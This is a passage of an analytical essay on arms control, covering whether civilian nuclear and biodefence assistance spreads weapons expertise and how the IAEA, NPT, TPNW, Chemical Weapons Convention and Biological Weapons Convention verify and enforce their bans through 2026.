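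In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Hymans (2011) traces this policy from that proposal to the IAEA's founding statute and Article IV of the NPT.

A country that wants nuclear electricity needs physicists, chemists and engineers, and it often sends some of them abroad to train. They return to teach others and run reactors that foreign companies supply. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, and a country that learns to separate it, a step called reprocessing, can put it into new fuel or into a bomb. An enrichment plant can likewise make either reactor fuel or bomb material. A country that can reprocess fuel or enrich uranium therefore has people who can make the material for a bomb, which is the hardest part of a weapons programme, even if none of them has designed a weapon.

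### India's peaceful explosion

In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor, later called Cirus, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors monitored it. Indian engineers built their own plant to separate the plutonium it produced, and in May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from Cirus. India, which had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, called this a peaceful nuclear explosion, which let it claim that it had kept its promise.

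Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the US Congress tightened the law on nuclear exports in 1978. The law required countries without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards before signing a cooperation agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It also provided for halting exports to a country that tested a nuclear device.

These penalties could not take back what Indian engineers had learned. They finished a half-built power reactor in Rajasthan without Canada's help and then built a research reactor larger than Cirus.

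The penalties did not last either. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell India nuclear fuel and reactor parts again, although India still had not signed the NPT. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (Fuhrmann 2008) attributes the change to American hopes that India would help counter China.

### Students who went home

South Africa also gained nuclear expertise through civilian work. Carrigan writes that in the 1950s it had scientists who understood nuclear theory but did not know how to build or run a nuclear programme. Some gained experience in European and American laboratories, where a few worked alongside veterans of the wartime bomb project. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Most of the training was in peaceful technology.

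South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and had started a seventh before it gave them up. According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, the country's remaining capabilities make it a possible exporter of nuclear know-how.

Britain, France, China and Pakistan also sent scientists abroad in the early years of their nuclear programmes. Carrigan thinks governments have watched the wrong people. They worried about weapons scientists leaving Russia, but hardly anyone monitored the foreigners who went there to study. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

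Carrigan's cases are mostly countries that built weapons or made progress towards them. They show that civilian training can help a weapons programme, but not how often it leads to one. Finding that out requires a comparison with countries that received help and never sought a bomb.

### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to cooperate on peaceful nuclear work. He found that countries receiving help were more likely than others to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He argues that assistance creates a body of experts and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a weapons programme easier and more tempting.

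Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical aid, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that countries were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel.

Neither finding proves that the help caused the weapons programmes, because governments that already want a bomb may be the most eager to ask for help. This selection effect can produce a strong correlation even if help makes no difference. Suppose ten out of 100 countries want a bomb, and half of those ten will start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them. None of the other 90 will start one. Eight of the ten get civilian help, as do 32 of the other 90. Four of the 40 countries with help will then start a programme, compared with one of the 60 without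 it, which makes countries with help six times as likely to start one.

Fuhrmann's own research strengthens this worry. In his 2008 thesis, he found that countries pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, while those that had legally renounced weapons were less likely. He also found that suppliers tend to help their allies and countries that share their enemies. A dangerous neighbour might therefore lead a country both to attract civilian help and to want a bomb.

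The thesis reduces part of the problem by using Cox regression, a statistical method that follows each country until an event occurs, here the start of a weapons programme, so help that arrives later can't count as a cause. But the method can't detect whether a government already wanted a bomb when it arranged civilian help before starting the programme.

Help with the fuel cycle teaches the skills closest to weapons work, so Brown and Kaplow's result could plausibly mean that such help causes weapons programmes. The result could also arise because this is the help that governments with secret weapons plans would most want. The IAEA can refuse requests for such help. Its board cancelled or suspended some projects in Iran, though the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* reports that developing countries objected to what they saw as political manipulation of the technical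 cooperation programme.

### Counting power stations

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2017) compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 to see whether those that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 percent a year, compared with 0.20 percent for the rest. When he counted only running reactors, the pattern reversed, with rates of 0.17 percent for countries with one and 0.25 percent for those without. These rates depend on very few events, since the 0.51 percent represents about four weapons programmes and the 0.17 percent represents one.

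Rich industrial countries can more easily afford both power stations and bombs, so Miller adjusted for wealth and industry. In other versions of the analysis, he adjusted for alliances, rivalries and type of government. He also used the reactors a country had in one year to predict whether it would start a weapons programme the next year, which made it less likely that the country had built the reactors for the weapons programme.

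After adjustment for wealth and industry, a nuclear power programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4. That would raise a yearly probability of 0.20 percent to about 0.28 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Having an industrial base multiplied the odds by 7.24. In seven of Miller's nine main versions of the analysis, countries with nuclear power were slightly less likely to seek weapons. He acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for very precise estimates, so a modest effect could still exist.

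The order of events also weakens the case that nuclear power causes weapons programmes. Twenty-eight countries had power programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Only five countries began a power programme before a weapons programme, and in one of them, Iran, work on the reactor had stopped by the time the weapons programme began. Of the five, only Argentina had a working power reactor first, and scholars still dispute whether it wanted a bomb.

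Nuclear power also did not clearly help countries succeed once they had decided to build weapons. Four of the nine that had power programmes obtained the bomb, as did three of the eight that did not. North Korea is hard to classify, and counting it as having had a power programme changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven.

Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements to train scientists or supply research reactors. Miller leaves out research reactors, so his measure would miss India's route through Cirus. On the other hand, more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

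Fuhrmann's measure comes closer to capturing expertise. Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, and he considers it almost true by definition that nuclear know-how helps. But he argues that political pressure offsets the extra ability.

### Why a power station can be a restraint

A country that depends on foreign fuel for its nuclear power could lose that supply if it tries to build weapons. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials discussing American pressure over their nuclear work said Taiwan had to give in. They expected nuclear power to provide half of the island's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats, and both countries gave up their weapons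 programmes in the late 1970s.

Sweden had planned to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product of generating electricity. By 1963 its officials had concluded that reactors using enriched American uranium made more financial sense, but buying the fuel meant accepting American inspections. The United States kept the price low to encourage countries to buy it. Miller acknowledges that Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea were easier to influence because they were all friendly to the United States.

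Power stations also attract attention from intelligence agencies. Miller examined 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. The agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8 percent of assessments when the country had a nuclear power programme and in 51.5 percent when it did not. They overestimated it in 48.1 percent and 15.2 percent respectively. About 37 percent of assessments were correct for countries with nuclear power and 33 percent for the rest, so nuclear power made the agencies more suspicious but hardly more accurate. Suspicion still has some value if it leads governments to act, and countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years when they had a power programme, compared with 8.9 percent when they had none.

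Foreign pressure against nuclear weapons programmes has often failed. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders believed that giving up their weapons programme would not end sanctions, because foreign governments also objected to apartheid. All three countries cited civilian power to justify building plants that later made bomb material.

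A ban on civilian nuclear work would remove these restraints but leave the secret route to a bomb open, since most states could probably build the basic centrifuges that Kemp studied. In 1983 the CIA thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead bought enrichment technology, mostly without other governments noticing.

Hymans goes further than Miller and argues that civilian cooperation can hamper a developing country's progress towards a bomb, because it changes who has influence at home. This fits his view that poor management holds weapons programmes back more than a lack of equipment does. But India and South Africa used foreign assistance well, so it would be rash to rely on such assistance making a country less competent.

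### Learning to defend against germs

The Biological Weapons Convention allows work with dangerous germs for protective purposes, so biodefence raises the same problem. To test a vaccine against anthrax, researchers have to grow the bacterium and expose vaccinated animals to it, often by making them inhale it. Someone planning an attack would need some of the same skills.

Some defensive projects come much closer to making a weapon. In Project Bacchus, around 2000, an American team built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same undetected. The team produced only harmless bacteria, but its members gained the practical experience that the Nth Country physicists never got. Critics argue that other governments cannot easily distinguish such projects from preparations for an attack, and might respond with projects of their own.

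Critics also point to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury heard the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel later said that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got the anthrax and the skill to use it from a lawful defensive programme.

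The US government responded to the 2001 anthrax letters by spending far more on biodefence, which gave more people experience with dangerous germs. If one trained person in 100,000 would carry out an attack in any given year, the chance of an attack is about 1 percent a year with 1,000 trained people and nearly 10 percent with 10,000. To keep the risk at 1 percent with 10,000 people, officials would have to screen out nine of every ten potential attackers. The Federal Select Agent Program turns some people away, but nobody knows how many of them would have done harm.

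Supporters of biodefence reply that ending defensive work would not stop attackers. A country without vaccine researchers would have been less prepared for the secret Soviet germ-weapons programme. And if Ouagrham-Gormley is right that successful germ weapons took experienced teams, one disloyal vaccine researcher would struggle to build a large arsenal, although the anthrax letters killed people without a large arsenal.

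Licensing adds to expertise in both nuclear power and biology, but oversight offsets the risk better in nuclear power. A government that needs foreign fuel every year has a reason to keep its promises, although that reason weakens if it learns to make its own fuel or if its supplier wants to stay on good terms with it. Trained biologists don't have that dependence on a foreign supplier, so overseeing them consists mainly of checking who they are and what they do at work. The weaker oversight in biology is a good reason to license fewer laboratories and train fewer people, but not to give up vaccines against germs that already exist. The case for defensive research is much weaker when the germ would exist only if a laboratory made it.

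## How the nuclear regime is enforced

A government that depends on foreign fuel has a reason to keep its nuclear promises, but other governments still need to know whether it does. The IAEA checks this as part of the bargain states made in the NPT.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It leaves five states with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give the weapons to anyone, not to help other countries make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In return for these promises and access to civilian nuclear technology, the other parties give up the bomb and accept inspections. The IAEA counts 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

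### Auditing uranium and plutonium

Inspection starts with what the state declares. The state sends the IAEA accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium, advance notice of transfers, and the design of each nuclear plant.

Inspectors then compare a plant's books with the state's reports and check that the material is there by counting and weighing items, using radiation detectors and sending small samples to a laboratory in Austria. They also check that the building matches its declared design. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or run equipment in secret. In 2023 the IAEA had about 26,000 seals and 1,376 cameras in use.

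The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the current values as 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacture. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

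Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships out 380 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If inspectors measure only 111 kg, the missing 9 kg is slightly more than one significant quantity. Somebody may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong. The accounts are less conclusive for a larger plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could seem to be missing even if nobody stole any. Inspectors therefore need the seals and cameras as well as the accounts.

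The IAEA was monitoring 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material in 2023. A system that tracked 99.99 percent of them, the success rate Merkle thought too low for a ban, would still lose about 24. However, much of the world's plutonium is in used reactor fuel, which is intensely radioactive and hard to process, so a thief could not easily turn it into a bomb.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification. The agency has just over 275 inspectors. In 2023 it made 3,136 inspections and other verification visits, which took 14,302 days, or about 52 per inspector. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* gives a similar total for 2025, more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities. Material under safeguards has grown by 37 percent since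 2010, but member states agreed to keep the 2026 budget at its 2025 level, with no increase for inflation.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s Iraq let inspectors check the nuclear material it declared while it secretly tried to enrich uranium, partly within its declared nuclear programme. The inspectors discovered the secret work only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA concluded that it was good at checking declared material but poorly equipped to find anything else.

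The agency made some improvements under legal powers it already had. Its inspectors began collecting dust from surfaces, because traces of plutonium or enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work, and it began using satellite images.

Other changes needed new powers, so in 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can choose to accept. It gives inspectors access to every stage of nuclear fuel production, from uranium mines to waste, and short-notice access to all buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also collect samples at locations outside declared sites. The state must report fuel research that uses no nuclear material, as well as the manufacture of sensitive equipment.

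The Additional Protocol allows the IAEA to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Without it, the agency can conclude this only about the material the state declared. By June 2024 the protocol was in force in 142 states. A government that plans to cheat has a reason to refuse it, though refusing may make other governments suspicious.

### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

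When inspectors find something they cannot explain, the IAEA first asks the state about it. If the answers are not credible, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. But any of the council's five permanent members, the same five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto such a decision.

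Nuclear material accounting gave early warning about North Korea, but enforcement did not stop it from getting a bomb. The country joined the NPT in 1985 and first let IAEA inspectors check its declaration in 1992. Their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them visit two sites that might have settled the matter, and the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for several years, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years' warning but found no way to stop North Korea that they were willing to use. According to its planning document *Safeguards in 2025*, the IAEA remains ready to return if North Korea asks.

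### Iran

The Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power stations. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the limit. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors visited three sites that Iran had never declared, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at all three.

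By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. At 60 percent, the stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Most of the effort in enrichment is spent at low concentrations, so Iran had already done nearly all the work needed to reach 90 percent. It produced this uranium openly, while inspectors were visiting its facilities almost every day.

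On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the day inspectors were due to visit the plant, and the United States later joined the attack. The visit never happened, and according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

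By the end of June 2025, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for their safety (IAEA 2026). By November it had again inspected many of the undamaged sites. Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had invoked a procedure to restore the old Security Council resolutions, a step that Iran says had no legal basis. Iran then abandoned its arrangement with the IAEA for resuming inspections.

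A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again. The United States and Iran signed an interim accord in June. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, thought the accord required inspections. Two days earlier, an Iranian minister had said there were no plans to allow them. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). When the council met in October, Russia and China voted against the agenda but could not veto it because the vote was procedural. They could still veto new sanctions.

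By 13 November 2026, some 17 months after the first attacks, the IAEA still could not verify where Iran's stockpile was. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi's report that the agency is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The agency therefore cannot meet its goal of detecting a diversion within one month in Iran, though this is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

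In a note published by the Iranian news agency ILNA, Iran's diplomats argue that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that a deputy foreign minister said inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. Military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. Other governments under suspicion may conclude that letting inspectors in helps an enemy prepare an attack; North Korea shut them out and was not bombed.

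### Can force remove expertise?

The American strike of June 2025, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a precedent, has had mixed results so far. Late in 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, so the attacks have at least delayed its programme. But they also ended the inspections that had kept track of its uranium. President Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme, yet he went to war again eight months later, saying he had to keep Iran from building a bomb.

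Israel also directly targeted people with nuclear expertise. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said that Israel had killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 and that losing the whole group would set Iran back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, replied that the blueprints would survive and that a new generation of doctoral students could work from them.

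Zarka and Fitzpatrick may both be partly right, because Zarka's claim concerns tacit knowledge and Fitzpatrick's concerns explicit knowledge. If Iran's weapons designers were as few as the American designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied, losing 14 could matter a great deal. But a bomb programme also needs people who can build and run centrifuges. Iran has trained such people for decades, so 14 deaths would hardly reduce that skill. The killings could also make the surviving scientists and their government want a bomb more.

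Evidence from earlier attacks on nuclear sites is mixed. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put far more people and money into secret work that inspectors missed. That work had produced no bomb by 1991, partly because of bad management. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it, but Syria had reportedly depended on North Korean help and so had less expertise of its own. Force probably works best against a country with a single plant that it could not build alone, which is not Iran's position.

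### Fewer nuclear states than people feared

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Six countries have built them since his warning, and one, South Africa, gave them up.

Nobody knows how much of this restraint the NPT caused. Kennedy was warning of a danger he hoped to avert rather than making a careful forecast. American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan gave them less need for a bomb, and Hymans's research suggests that many governments could not have managed a weapons project anyway. Of the six countries that built weapons after 1963, only North Korea had joined the NPT first. The treaty's good record partly reflects who joined, since states that wanted a bomb could stay out.

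The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it, and they must agree unanimously on any final document. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed to produce one and that the last agreed document dates from 2010.

Delegates had spent four weeks weakening the 2026 text. They removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance and all concern about North Korea's programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). They also dropped a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February. The two countries own about 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, so states without nuclear weapons could fairly complain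 that the disarmament half of the bargain was not being kept.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran for the conference's failure to agree on a final document. He argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them. In an interview with Chernenko (2026) of the newspaper *Kommersant*, the head of Russia's delegation blamed actions by Israel and the United States. The treaty and its inspections remain in force without a final document, but three failures in a row make it less likely that the parties will agree on stricter inspections or a penalty for leaving.

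### A complete ban on nuclear weapons

Some governments have stopped waiting for the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm and have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 and has no exception for existing arsenals. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third Meeting*, its parties may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not host another country's weapons or help anyone else break these rules.

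By late 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Supporters expect the treaty to work through stigma, much as Leahy hopes a ban on superintelligence would. They argue that if most of the world treats the weapons as illegitimate, voters, banks and allies will put pressure on the governments that have them. The treaty's members say it complements the NPT.

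The United States, Britain and France rejected the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, saying it ignored real security threats and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credit with preserving peace in Europe and North Asia. Other critics expect public pressure to disarm to fall mainly on democracies, since campaigners have little chance of shaming North Korea's government. They also point out that the treaty left the details of verifying disarmament to be settled later.

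The parties to this treaty, often shortened to TPNW, met in New York to review it for the first time and finished on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, but 46 countries that had not signed came as observers. The parties called for human control of all nuclear weapons because of the risks of AI in command systems. They also agreed to a programme that matches communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but they put off creating a trust fund. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that members still saw a need to advance a mechanism for verifying disarmament.

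Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the conference had already influenced nuclear powers. According to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, her two examples were that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had expanded compensation for victims of its own tests. Stigma may have caused these changes, but they concern past tests, and neither country gave up a warhead. A ban that binds only states without the weapon can strengthen their resolve never to acquire it, but it has not yet led any nuclear state to disarm.

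### Watching material instead of knowledge

The IAEA monitors nuclear material because no nuclear bomb works without it, and because inspectors can weigh it, seal it and detect its traces. They could not measure an engineer's knowledge in the same way, and the Nth Country Experiment suggested that restricting access to the physics would offer little protection anyway. Governments would also be unlikely to let inspectors question every nuclear engineer.

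One weakness of this choice is latency. Iran's engineers learned to enrich uranium to 60 percent in plants that inspectors monitored. The IAEA could measure the uranium but could not limit the engineers' skill. That skill became more dangerous when the inspectors lost track of the material, because people who know how to finish the work can do it faster.

Another weakness is that much of the work on a weapon, such as calculating how a bomb would behave or testing its conventional explosives, involves no nuclear material. The Additional Protocol covers some research done without nuclear material, but only research on the fuel cycle, so it does not give inspectors a general right to look for weapons design work.

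The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends partly on the designers' expertise. The IAEA uses 8 kg as its "significant quantity", but the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, and a skilled designer today could manage with less. A state with better designers could therefore build a bomb from so little plutonium that inspectors might never detect the loss in their accounts.

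## How the chemical and biological weapons bans are enforced

Unlike nuclear bombs, chemical and biological weapons have no common ingredient for inspectors to track, and the industries that could make them also produce pesticides, plastics, medicines and beer. Governments have still banned both kinds of weapon outright. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what inspectors add to a ban.

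### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. It starts from a very broad definition of a toxic chemical, which in the treaty text published by the University of Oslo is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, however it is made.

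A government therefore cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. The definition also covers ordinary chemicals. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but an air force that drops cylinders of it on a town has used a chemical weapon. Under a separate rule, police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare, because soldiers under a gas attack may not know which gas it is and might reply with something worse.

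Inspectors need something more definite than a purpose, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the drafters chose the chemicals by how toxic they are, whether armies had used them and how useful they are to industry. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents that Britain lets 11 organisations hold. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that it makes in bulk. Inspectors may also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since their owners might be able to convert them to make weapons.

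The schedules determine what inspectors check, but the ban also covers any unlisted poison that someone intends to use as a weapon.

### Declarations, inspections and destruction

A state that joins the convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons, the factories that made them and the relevant parts of its civilian industry. OPCW inspectors then visit the declared sites to check the declarations. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for student debates, explains that the OPCW sends samples to a network of independent laboratories, which must keep passing tests to stay in it.

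Routine visits cannot find undeclared sites, so any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* overview describes the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. But the detailed rules allow the accused state to keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, and to cover sensitive equipment before they enter. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can also cancel a request by a three-quarters vote.

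No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and if inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can claim to be innocent. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. The possibility of an inspection can still deter cheating, but it deters less once governments notice that their rivals are reluctant to request one.

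The convention's greatest success is the destruction of old stockpiles. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in total, and inspectors verified that they destroyed all of it. The United States finished last, on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky (OPCW, 2023). According to an editorial from the American government broadcaster VOA, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction.

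Destroying the weapons took much longer than the drafters intended. They had set a deadline of ten years, with a possible extension to 2012, but disposing of leaking shells near American towns was slow and politically difficult. Destroying the weapons also left the chemists' knowledge intact, but a state that wanted its arsenal back would have to rebuild the factories, and inspectors would have some chance of noticing.

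### What Syria did not declare

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets carrying nerve gas at Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that more than 1,400 people died, most of them women and children. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, which then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2014 the OPCW announced the end of its mission to destroy the declared stockpile.

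The attacks continued. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that UN and OPCW investigators repeatedly concluded that government forces had used the nerve agent sarin and barrel bombs filled with chlorine. Syria and its ally Russia denied it. Destroying stockpiles could not prevent the chlorine attacks, because Syria could still obtain chlorine for civilian use. The sarin attacks were a plainer failure of inspection, since Syria must have hidden some of its stock or made more.

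Other governments had trouble agreeing on a response. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying the attackers. The next year the convention's parties voted to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member in this way, according to AP (2026). This largely symbolic penalty came eight years after Ghouta. The United States also bombed Syrian military sites in 2017 and 2018, but it made those decisions outside the convention.

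Wang Daxue, a Chinese diplomat, complained in 2025 that the parties had become divided and too quick to vote instead of seeking consensus (China Daily, 2025). Votes do divide an organisation, but a strict consensus rule would have let Syria's allies block both the investigations and the suspension.

Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years, but they could not resolve those doubts until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 other sites may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program. Syria's delegate told the Security Council that OPCW teams had visited 23 sites by January 2026 with the new government's help, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

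In May 2026 inspectors announced that they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at undeclared sites. The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such operation in Syria since 2014. In early November inspectors found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy* reports that Syria wants a timetable for finishing the work.

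The change of government therefore revealed what ten years of inspections had missed. But without the convention's inspectors, Assad would have had another 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to use in the rest of the civil war, and rebels or jihadists might have captured some of them.

### Poisonings in Salisbury and Siberia

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. Six months later somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to them, died in July 2018 after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison.

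The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, one of the Soviet-designed nerve agents known as Novichoks. The OPCW did not say in its report who had used it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

In 2019 the parties added Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first time they had changed the lists. The following year the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. Using it was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, which also covers unlisted chemicals.

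Routine inspections could hardly have prevented either attack. An assassin needs only a tiny quantity, and the convention lets states keep small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for research into protection against chemical weapons. Inspections make large arsenals harder to hide, which matters far more for preventing mass harm, but they give little protection against a government that wants to kill one person.

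### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine has asked the OPCW several times to test samples from its front line with Russia. In each of its reports of November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025, the OPCW found a riot control agent, the legal category that includes tear gas. Using such agents in warfare is banned. The OPCW did not identify who had used the agent in any of these reports, because Ukraine had requested technical help, not a finding of responsibility.

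In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot control agents in Ukraine, along with a choking agent used in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russia's use of chemicals had become widespread. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of doing the same. Laboratory evidence that a riot control agent was used is strong, but the public evidence about who used it comes mainly from Ukraine and its supporters.

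In March 2026 Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, told the Executive Council that everyone involved must take robust measures against non-compliance (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)). Russia had lost its seat on that council in a 2023 election, but the parties had suspended only Syria's vote, not Russia's. Russia is a large country with many trading partners, which makes it harder to punish than Syria, a small country that was in the middle of a civil war.

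### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose. It forbids germs and toxins in types or quantities that protective, medical or other peaceful work would not justify, along with equipment for using them in war. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal article, notes that no binding treaty in this field mentions synthetic biology, but lawyers generally read such treaties as covering new technologies. The ban should therefore apply to a germ built from manufactured DNA.

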